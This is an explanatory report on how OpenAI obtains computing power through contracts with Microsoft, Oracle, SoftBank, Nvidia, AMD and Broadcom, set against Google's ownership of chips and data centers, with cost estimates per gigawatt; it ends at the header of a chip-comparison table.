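# How OpenAI uses compute deals to make up for the chips and data centers it does not own

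## Why does OpenAI rent computing power that Google owns?

OpenAI trains and runs its artificial intelligence (AI) models mostly on chips that other companies design, in data centers that other companies own and finance. Google, one of its main rivals, designs most of its own AI chips, installs them in its own data centers and has income from a huge advertising business. Owning several stages of production in this way is called vertical integration. OpenAI has instead sought chips and data centers through contracts. Since January 2025 it has signed very large agreements with Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and others. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending by the end of October 2025.

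Those contracts are for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. To train a model, thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A company can plan a training run as a single project, but its inference bill rises with every new user and every longer task. Both training and inference run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI. The most common are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to many customers. A few large companies also design custom accelerators for themselves.

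### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centers in gigawatts of power because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to *AI data centers*, by the industry research group Epoch AI, AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts by July 2026, about as much as New York state. Some announcements count all the power a site draws, while others count only the power that reaches the computers, measured in IT-gigawatts.

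Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion to build. Around $30 billion of that, more than two thirds, goes to computing hardware, including the chips, which is the part that wears out or becomes outdated fastest. The remaining $14 billion pays for the building, electrical and cooling equipment, construction labor and land.

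Owning the computing hardware is risky because its annual cost depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI also modeled a one-gigawatt site owned and run by a large American cloud company, and estimated its full cost at about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. That cost rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing hardware lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A company that rents pays the owner to take this risk, unless its lease is as long as the chips' working life.

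### Four stages of supply

Google differs most from the other hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, in chip design. It holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), supply about three quarters of that, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The others rely mainly on Nvidia chips. In January 2025 OpenAI had no chip of its own in service.

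It had no large data centers of its own either. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $24 billion a year earlier, and expects to spend about $200 billion in the whole of 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, as Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported. If all of the 2026 money went into AI sites at Epoch AI's price, it would build about four and a half gigawatts. (Some of it goes elsewhere, and Google probably pays less for a TPU than others pay for a comparable Nvidia chip.)

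At the next stage, cloud operation, Google rents machines to outside customers and has begun to sell complete TPU systems. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. OpenAI, by contrast, was a cloud customer in January 2025, using Microsoft's Azure. Google's 25% share overstates what its own AI researchers can use, because according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they share the machines with Google's other services and with cloud customers.

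Google's lead has changed most in capital. For years its businesses earned more cash than it could spend on data centers. In the third quarter of 2026 they brought in $42.3 billion, but capital spending was 121% of that, so free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, adds that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale to fund AI construction. Its filing for the quarter also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments to future spending, some running past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

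That sum is not far below OpenAI's $1.4 trillion. But Alphabet had revenue of $127.6 billion in a single quarter to help cover it, and lenders can consider its $26.2 billion profit from that quarter. In January 2025, OpenAI depended on outside investors, most importantly Microsoft.

Google also relies on other companies for its chips. It owns no chip factory, so contract manufacturers make the TPUs it designs, and Epoch AI counts its parent company, Alphabet, among the largest owners of Nvidia compute. OpenAI relied on other companies more than Google did, but its position was more common. By Epoch AI's count, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other AI developers had few places to get computing power except from one of those five.

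Renting may also be less of a handicap than it looks. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, interviewed in August 2026 for *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), expects OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each unit of it and can outbid everybody else. His forecast depends on enough compute being available to bid for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the two companies have been able to grow faster than the world's total supply only because they started with a small share of it. Once they hold a large share, they can't grow much faster than the supply does.

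### How Microsoft's hold loosened

OpenAI's dependence on Azure goes back to a 2019 partnership agreement, which Lockwood gives as the starting point of the later terms. Microsoft supplied money and machines, and in return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI, then a young research company, got access to very large computers without having to build any, but it also tied its growth to how much Microsoft was willing to build.

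On January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data-center venture, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). When OpenAI wanted more compute, it could go to another supplier only if Microsoft declined to provide it. Microsoft also approved OpenAI building additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models", and OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure at the same time. Other suppliers could now compete for OpenAI's business, but they had to negotiate knowing that Microsoft could take it.

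Microsoft's right of first refusal lasted nine months. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed Microsoft to agree to new terms. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up the right. Axios wrote that the trade made sense for both sides, since OpenAI's plans far exceeded anything Microsoft would want on its own balance sheet.

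The $250 billion would cover the cost of just under six gigawatts for five years, at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year. Microsoft will want a profit on top of its costs, so OpenAI will get less than that. Even so, the deal that let OpenAI buy computing power from other companies also made it one of Azure's largest customers for years ahead.

Azure still had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which software developers pay to use its models. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now serve all its products, including the API, through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new products normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The change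 probably helps OpenAI's supply of compute indirectly, because a cloud company that can sell OpenAI's models to its own customers has one more reason to build capacity for OpenAI.

### Altman's case for buying so much

The freedom to buy elsewhere does not explain why OpenAI buys so much computing power. The main source on that question is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has argued publicly for the purchases since 2025. His emphasis has changed over that time.

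In September 2025, Altman wrote in his blog post *Abundant Intelligence* that almost everyone would want more AI working for them, and that OpenAI needed inference compute to serve them and training compute to keep improving the models. He suggested that with 10 gigawatts AI might work out how to cure cancer, or might tutor every student on earth, and that a world short of compute would have to choose between the two. He also wrote that "increasing compute is the literal key to increasing revenue". His goal was a "factory" that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

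The post gives no evidence for the cancer or tutoring examples and qualifies both with "maybe". The figure of a gigawatt a week is firmer. It amounts to 52 gigawatts a year, roughly as much power as all AI used worldwide in mid-2026. In a livestream the following month, Altman put OpenAI's existing commitments at about $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, or about $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. He hoped to lower that to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life. At that price, a gigawatt a week would cost just over $1 trillion a year, the sum Axios reported as OpenAI's eventual ambition. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, it would cost nearly $2.3 trillion, although the two estimates may not count the same costs. The plan therefore assumed that the cost of compute would fall by more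 than half.

In a 2026 interview at Stanford, Altman described a huge shortage of compute and said he expected it to last because demand would grow faster than the hardware, according to 李's Chinese-language report, *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*. He compared AI with electricity, saying people would use more of it if the price fell tenfold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a roundtable that because of the shortage, "we have to make hard decisions on what models we actually train" and on which products to expand, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

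Both men run a company that needs investors and suppliers to believe in the shortage, so their word alone is weak evidence. Google Cloud's revenue has doubled, however, which suggests that they are right about demand. It is harder to tell how much the shortage limits OpenAI. In October 2026 Altman said the company had spent roughly $10 million of compute on one proof, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and several hundred million dollars on mathematics overall, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). He defended the spending as a way to learn how large teams of AI agents behave, but it also shows that OpenAI has some choice in how it uses its compute.

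Altman recounted the history of OpenAI's compute purchases on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* on July 28, 2026. Its publisher, Colossus, billed the episode as covering the decision to buy compute "at a scale nobody thought was rational". Altman said GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, convinced him that AI would do economically valuable work, and OpenAI then began calling cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers. Nearly all of them replied that the plan was crazy and that no industry grew in a straight line, according to a transcript that 龙 published in Chinese as *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Altman compared the process to raising money for a startup, where most people refuse and one or two acceptances are enough. Microsoft agreed first, and Oracle's later agreement was also important. In hindsight, Altman thought OpenAI had not bet enough.

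The same interview shows that Altman was less sure at the time than this story implies. He said the biggest worry in early 2025 was whether revenue would arrive to match the compute OpenAI was buying. The company expanded into consumer apps and media partly to use the GPUs it had already contracted for, and he now blames that expansion for a hard year. Unlike Google, OpenAI could not rent spare machines to cloud customers, so its long contracts carried a real risk of buying too much, even though that did not happen.

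Three days after the podcast, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, set out a more guarded policy in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). Friar wrote that the aim was to have the right capacity at the right time to meet credible demand, "not to build the most infrastructure". OpenAI did not need to own every asset and could "own, partner, or buy", depending on which made the most economic sense. Friar tied the pace of building to technical and commercial milestones, whereas Altman had set the target in gigawatts per week ten months earlier.

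Altman returned to the subject on October 29, 2026, in a conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison, released as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). He still said that demand for capable, cheap models "only goes one way". He said that a few years ago it was hard to spend even a dollar of compute usefully on a single problem, but a user can now run 10,000 teams of agents at once.

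Altman's account of what limits chip supply had changed. In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he had named energy as the binding constraint on chip-building. A year later, Collison asked why high prices for memory and chips had not brought out more supply, and Altman answered, "I think the invisible hand is failing right now." He explained that memory makers stay cautious because they remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his remedy is for OpenAI to do more of the work itself. The company has made its own chip and is learning to build data centers, and Altman hopes that AI-controlled robots will one day run chip factories and put up the buildings. He acknowledged that this would solve the shortage only "over a long period of time".

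## How do the data-center deals with Oracle and SoftBank work?

OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025. Its partners were SoftBank, a Japanese investment group; Oracle, an American software and cloud company; and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, while Oracle invested and supplied technology. Together, the four pledged to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of American data centers over four years, according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). That is $50 billion per gigawatt, a little above Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion.

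The partners presented Stargate as one new company that would raise this money and build the sites. Within six months, OpenAI was using the name more loosely, for an "overarching AI infrastructure platform" that included its partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. OpenAI got the gigawatts through contracts with individual suppliers, each of which had to raise its own money. OpenAI is the customer in its contracts with both Oracle and SoftBank's energy company, but the terms are otherwise very different.

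### What Oracle sells to OpenAI

In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. This was in addition to a site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle had begun delivering Nvidia machines the month before. OpenAI said the new capacity and the Abilene site would together total more than 5 gigawatts and 2 million chips.

The price, about $300 billion over roughly five years, became public that September. The contract was the main reason Oracle's backlog of signed orders jumped to $455 billion, according to CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*. OpenAI would owe an average of $60 billion a year when its revenue was about $10 billion, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*.

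Oracle secures buildings and power, buys and installs the accelerators, and runs the site as a cloud service. Press reports at the time said OpenAI would start buying under the contract in 2027. Until Oracle delivers the service, it counts the contracted amount as a "remaining performance obligation", meaning revenue it expects to record later. Oracle has to spend heavily well before most of OpenAI's payments arrive, and it borrows to cover the gap.

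Oracle has ways to spend less of its own money. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk described arrangements in which customers bring their own chips, so Oracle pays nothing for them upfront, according to The Stack's *Oracle defends debt led AI land grab*. TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* reports that project loans tied to particular data centers pay for part of the expansion.

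If all 4.5 gigawatts ran for the full five years, OpenAI would pay about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. Epoch AI puts a large cloud company's full cost at $8.5 billion, or $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts only three years. Oracle would make a good profit in the first case and almost none in the second. (The real price per gigawatt is probably higher, since the capacity will arrive gradually, but Oracle also pays more to borrow than its larger rivals do.)

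### How Oracle is paying for it

The other big cloud companies had paid for most of their data centers with their own cash. Oracle already had about $106 billion of debt in late 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by The Stack. That autumn, it planned around $35 billion in capital spending for the fiscal year ending in May 2026. It spent $55.7 billion, and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). Management reportedly expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the current fiscal year.

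In February 2026 Oracle announced that it would raise $50 billion through debt and new shares. Investors were nervous that week about OpenAI, Oracle's main customer, because of a report that Nvidia might back away from a planned investment in OpenAI. Oracle replied that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments", according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). It also said it did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026, but by November it was raising debt again.

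Oracle set a limit on its fundraising at an investor day on October 28. It had already sold $20 billion of new shares, and it promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt, apart from refinancing old debt. It said capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and reach at least $30 billion the year after. Most investors had expected free cash flow to be negative even then, 财联社 reported, and Oracle's shares rose almost 11% that day. They had lost about 60% of their value since the previous year's investor meeting.

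Oracle finished raising the $20 billion in early November. On November 20, one minute after the stock market closed, it announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, but didn't name any (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $200 billion to build, so the latest $20 billion can only be the last piece of the funding. Oracle confirmed that the total includes vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to, invest in or guarantee the debts of their customer, and described further talks with vendors as "additional options". Its statement covers only the money needed to build. Oracle's forecast of positive cash flow still depends on OpenAI paying on time, because OpenAI's $60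 billion a year would be more than a quarter of the $225 billion in revenue Oracle is aiming for in fiscal 2030.

Construction is easier to check than the finances. OpenAI was running early training and inference at Abilene in July 2025, and it later trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. By November 2026, Oracle described the campus as nearly complete. The next large site, at Shackelford in Texas, had all its permits, and Oracle expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips there within weeks. Oracle has delivered a working site, but most of the 4.5 gigawatts has yet to be delivered.

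### The lease in Pike County, Ohio

SoftBank's largest data-center project for OpenAI took longer to arrange. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 IT-gigawatts for 20 years at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank-owned developer of power plants and data centers, will build, own and operate the campus. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that OpenAI and SoftBank had put $1 billion into SB Energy some months before the lease announcement, which makes OpenAI a part-owner of its landlord.

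SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation, which will support 8 gigawatts of computers, according to the companies' joint release (Nvidia, 2026). Cooling and electrical losses take up part of the power at any data center. News reports often call this a 10-gigawatt project, a figure that refers to the power supply.

OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly delivered over existing power lines, and the rest in stages until 2032. It starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available to lease. If construction is late, OpenAI goes without the compute in the meantime, and SB Energy has to carry its debts for longer.

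Delays are quite likely after the first stage. Plans for the campus include 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, but the developer is seeking approval for a plant of only about 2 gigawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. Construction should begin in early 2027. The site also needs about 50 miles of very high-voltage transmission line, which still required state approval in August. In July the state's environmental regulator found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information. OpenAI made the project conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

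### How Nvidia's guarantee works

Financing is difficult because SB Energy has to borrow for many years against rent from a company that has never made a profit. Nvidia agreed to reduce that risk and attached a model of the contract to its quarterly filing of August 26 (Nvidia, 2026). Under the contract, the landlord accepts the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signs.

The contract is a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if a leased asset is worth less than a set amount after the tenant defaults. Car leases often work similarly, as Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. The guarantee applies to the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts, and Nvidia can choose to extend its support to the remaining 3.75.

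Either OpenAI's insolvency or a failure to pay that continues past the grace periods can trigger it. In both cases, the landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. The landlord must first warn Nvidia, which may pay in OpenAI's place to keep the lease in force.

After a trigger, Nvidia has a set period to check the facts and choose what to do. It can take over the lease or pass it to a company of its choice. It can have the landlord look for a new tenant, or put the site up for sale. It can also let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while covering certain costs.

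If a new lease or a sale brings in less than the guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference. The filing divides the 4.25 gigawatts into nine phases, so an average phase accounts for about $11.7 billion of the $105 billion cap on Nvidia's payments. If OpenAI defaulted soon after such a phase opened and the landlord could recover only $8 billion, Nvidia would owe roughly $3.7 billion. This example is simplified because Nvidia removed the exact formula from the public version of the filing. The tenant is an OpenAI affiliate whose parent company has guaranteed the lease. The landlord must also seek payment from that parent and from any insurance, and whatever it collects reduces Nvidia's liability dollar for dollar.

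Dina says the arrangement backs the buildings and not the rent. That is broadly right, although Nvidia says the guarantees cover "defined portions of lease and power payments". They do not cover the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes.

Nvidia's $105 billion exposure is also still some time away. Each phase has its own guarantee, which generally takes effect only when that phase's lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal 2029, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia owes no shortfall payment on a building until the building meets the agreed conditions for service, so SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the risk that it is late or never finished. The guaranteed amount then falls over each phase's 20-year lease.

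The guarantee can end much earlier than that. In effect, OpenAI relies on Nvidia's standing with lenders until it has its own. Nvidia is released if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating (the public version leaves out the required level) or provides a letter of credit or similar security from a strong enough bank or insurer. A replacement tenant with a good enough rating would also release Nvidia.

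The cap comes to almost $25 billion per IT-gigawatt, well above the $14 billion that Epoch AI estimates for everything in a data center except the computing hardware, probably partly because the guarantee also covers power and transmission costs. It does not cover the chips. Epoch AI's estimate implies that filling all 8 gigawatts with computing hardware would cost about $240 billion, which has to be financed separately. The contract allows for Nvidia-owned equipment in the buildings and lets Nvidia enter to inspect or repossess it, which suggests that Nvidia may rent out some machines instead of selling them.

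In return, the campus will use Nvidia computing systems exclusively for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects each generation of hardware there to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to the brokerage Webull. Its gross profit margin was 75% in the latest quarter, so one generation could earn it more gross profit than the guarantee's maximum cost. The guarantee's benefit to Nvidia is smaller than that profit, because Nvidia could sell many of the same chips to other customers while they are scarce. This comparison doesn't account for the value of OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia or settle whether such support makes the financing circular.

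### Whose credit supports each site

In Texas, lenders rely mainly on Oracle for repayment. Oracle has issued bonds and shares in its own name, and bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including its older software business. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the money, but it would also have the chips and could rent them to another customer. Keeping an investment-grade credit rating is one of Oracle's priorities, partly because it needs that rating to build for OpenAI.

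SB Energy has no comparable business to borrow against. Its lenders in Ohio will rely first on OpenAI's rent, then on the value of the buildings, and then on Nvidia to cover part of any loss. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in 145 billion lower* (2026) says Nvidia's support is meant to help SB Energy secure financing. The guarantee is smaller than the figure of up to $250 billion in earlier reports, so SB Energy and its lenders may have to carry more risk than they first hoped.

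In both deals, OpenAI gets the use of a very large amount of data-center capacity without borrowing the money to build it. In return, it pays the supplier a profit, makes long commitments and, in Ohio, gives up the choice of chips. A 20-year lease lasts through several generations of accelerators, so if another company or OpenAI itself designs a better chip, OpenAI will have to install it somewhere else.

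### Georgia and the question of ownership

OpenAI plans a 3.2-gigawatt data center in southeastern Georgia for 2028. For this one, it will lead the design and financing itself, hoping to build faster and at lower total cost, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. It expects to spend at least $20 billion to qualify for local incentives, and construction will need at least $10 billion more. The chips would add about $96 billion to that, by Epoch AI's estimate.

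About a month after news of the Georgia project, OpenAI's head of data centers, Chris Malone, left the company. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* links his departure to a wider shift at OpenAI, from relying primarily on Stargate to using more capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But the article also reports that more than half a dozen sites are still under active development and that OpenAI continues to work on large projects of its own.

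These accounts are compatible because Georgia's 3.2 gigawatts is about a quarter of the 12.5 gigawatts that OpenAI has arranged through Oracle's 2025 contract and the Ohio lease, so renting remains its main method. OpenAI also has a financial reason to prefer renting. It is preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* points out that investors in such a sale like to see high future profits and little debt. Leading one project may still be worthwhile because it teaches OpenAI how to build data centers. Sachin Katti, its vice president for compute strategy, said the company would develop a standard data-center design and publish it for others to use.

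The Georgia project will depend on OpenAI's own credit more than the Texas or Ohio projects do. Borrowing for data centers is expensive even for companies with much stronger finances. In the summer of 2026 Meta, which has a large and profitable advertising business, paid 7.5% interest on $12.55 billion of bonds for a site in west Texas. OpenAI would probably have to pay more, unless it used investors' money or found another company to guarantee its debts.

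## What did Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom agree to, and what came of it?

In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced three agreements for computing hardware, the most expensive part of a data center. It planned to use at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and 10 gigawatts of chips it would design itself and develop with Broadcom. These 26 gigawatts overlap with the capacity Oracle and SoftBank are building, because many of the chips will go into the same buildings.

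### Nvidia's $100 billion plan

The Nvidia agreement was a letter of intent, a signed but normally non-binding statement of what the parties plan to agree. OpenAI (2025) announced on September 22, 2025, that Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. Constellation Research calculated this as $10 billion per gigawatt. The first gigawatt, using Vera Rubin chips, was due in the second half of 2026, and the companies expected to settle the details within weeks.

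At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's money would have covered a little under a quarter of the cost, and OpenAI and its landlords would have had to find the rest. In return, Nvidia would have gained a stake in OpenAI and a very large customer for its chips. Paying in steps would also have limited Nvidia's risk, since it would owe less if OpenAI built less.

The letter never became a contract. In December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the deal was still unsigned and that Nvidia's sales outlook didn't depend on it, according to Fortune (2025). At the end of January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the plan had stalled because some people inside Nvidia had doubts, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately criticized a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business.

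Wu and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* that Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". But the next day he confirmed the main point, telling reporters in Taipei that "it was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time". Asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he said that was up to OpenAI. The announcement supports Huang's claim that it was not a commitment, since it described only what Nvidia intended to do.

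Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares, and the purchase did not depend on how many chips OpenAI installed. OpenAI announced the purchase in February as part of a larger funding round, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI closes USD110b funding round led by Amazon, Nvidia, Softbank*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that OpenAI had completed the round by April 1, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. At that valuation, $30 billion buys about 3.5% of the company.

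Nvidia may not have paid the full $30 billion at once. New investments added a net $31.0 billion to its holdings in private companies in the six months to July 26, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). Only $17.9 billion of that came in the first three months, when OpenAI's round closed. Nvidia also invested in other private companies during the period, so OpenAI had probably received well under $30 billion by late April.

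OpenAI's plans to use Nvidia's chips have grown, even though Nvidia invested less than a third of the proposed cash. *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, compared with 10 gigawatts in the letter. Nvidia now also helps OpenAI through a guarantee in Ohio. If Nvidia extends its support to the rest of the campus there, the total could rise to 16 gigawatts, which Nvidia valued at about $600 billion.

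The count combines existing commitments with planned ones, so it doesn't measure firm orders. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin, its newest chips, only in the quarter that started on July 27, and in November Oracle had not yet handed over the first racks at its Shackelford site. OpenAI has probably received only part of the first gigawatt that it and Nvidia had planned for the second half of 2026.

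### AMD's rebate in shares

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, signed a supply contract with OpenAI on October 5, 2025. It covers up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct GPUs, but OpenAI made a binding commitment to only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). To encourage OpenAI to order the rest, AMD gave it a warrant, which lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each once set conditions are met.

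OpenAI earns the shares in batches. The first batch vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the warrant vests in full only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. Even after a batch vests, OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can take the shares. It loses any shares it hasn't qualified for by October 5, 2030. AMD removed the detailed schedule from the public version of the contract.

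Purchases by approved third parties also count toward the total. If a cloud company buys AMD chips to rent to OpenAI, OpenAI can earn AMD shares without buying the chips itself, though it will pay for the chips over time through rent.

As a simplified example, suppose each gigawatt earns OpenAI an equal sixth of the warrant's shares, or 26.7 million. When the companies announced the deal, AMD had 1.62 billion shares and a market value of $267 billion, according to RTÉ, or about $165 a share. At that price, the 26.7 million shares would be worth $4.4 billion, and OpenAI would pay about $267,000 for them. If the computing hardware for a gigawatt costs $30 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, the warrant would cut OpenAI's net cost by about 15%, to $25.6 billion.

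The discount grows with AMD's share price. At $600 a share, the same batch would be worth $16 billion, more than half the cost of the hardware. OpenAI could not collect all six batches at $165 a share, because the later ones require higher share prices. The contract supports reading the warrant as a rebate, since the two companies agreed to treat it as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes.

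AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because their stake would fall from 100% to about 91% if AMD issued all 160 million shares. They would probably accept that at $600 a share, since their own shares would be worth more than three and a half times what they were at $165. If the deal did little to raise AMD's share price, OpenAI would earn fewer shares.

The rebate comes late for OpenAI, because it or its cloud supplier has to pay for a gigawatt of chips before the shares vest. OpenAI can then sell the shares and put the money toward the next order, so the warrant is more useful for continuing a large program than for starting one.

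In February 2026 AMD gave Meta terms similar to OpenAI's. Meta received a warrant for another 160 million shares, also tied to 6 gigawatts of purchases and a final share price target of $600, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. AMD seems to be using its shares to win very large customers from Nvidia, whose chips most of them already use. If OpenAI and Meta earned all the shares on offer, they would together own about 16% of AMD.

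AMD planned to ship the first MI450 chips in the second half of 2026. The first shares depend on delivery of a whole gigawatt, so OpenAI has probably not earned any yet. In August, Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president of hardware, still named AMD among the suppliers the company would need, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### Why design a chip with Broadcom?

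Broadcom helps other companies turn their own chip designs into working products. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI covers 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs, much as Google does with its TPUs. The first accelerator under the agreement, Jalapeño, is for inference only.

A custom chip can save money partly because the supplier takes less profit. At its gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges $100 on average for products that cost it $25 to make and deliver. Broadcom's margins are lower but still high, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for Dylan Patel's research firm, SemiAnalysis. At a 60% margin, for example, a supplier with the same $25 cost would charge $62.50.

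The other saving comes from the chip's design. To answer a user's request, a chip first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to fetch large amounts of data from memory, and its arithmetic units can sit idle until the data arrives. Jalapeño keeps more of that data close to the part of the chip that needs it, which saves time and electricity, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

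Saving electricity is worth more to OpenAI than the money it takes off the power bill. Shan and colleagues write that the company is short of data-center power rather than money or floor space. A chip that produces more tokens per watt therefore lets OpenAI serve more customers from a building it already rents.

OpenAI has to weigh these savings against the cost of engineers, design work and software, which it must pay before it has a usable chip. Nvidia can spread such costs over many customers, but OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño to others, so it needs to use many of the chips itself. A custom chip can also fail to reach large-scale use. Shan and colleagues point to Meta and Microsoft, whose in-house programs started much earlier but have struggled to get going.

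### How Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's chips

OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, on June 24, 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), they took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, and OpenAI used its own AI models to speed up parts of the work. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI had therefore nearly finished designing the chip when it announced the 10-gigawatt plan with Broadcom.

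In August OpenAI published a comparison with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which belong to the generation before Vera Rubin. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, and three openly available models. Two of those tests used the GB300:

| Model | Jalapeño's peak output per watt, relative to the GB300 | Time to complete a request, Jalapeño | Time to complete a request, GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
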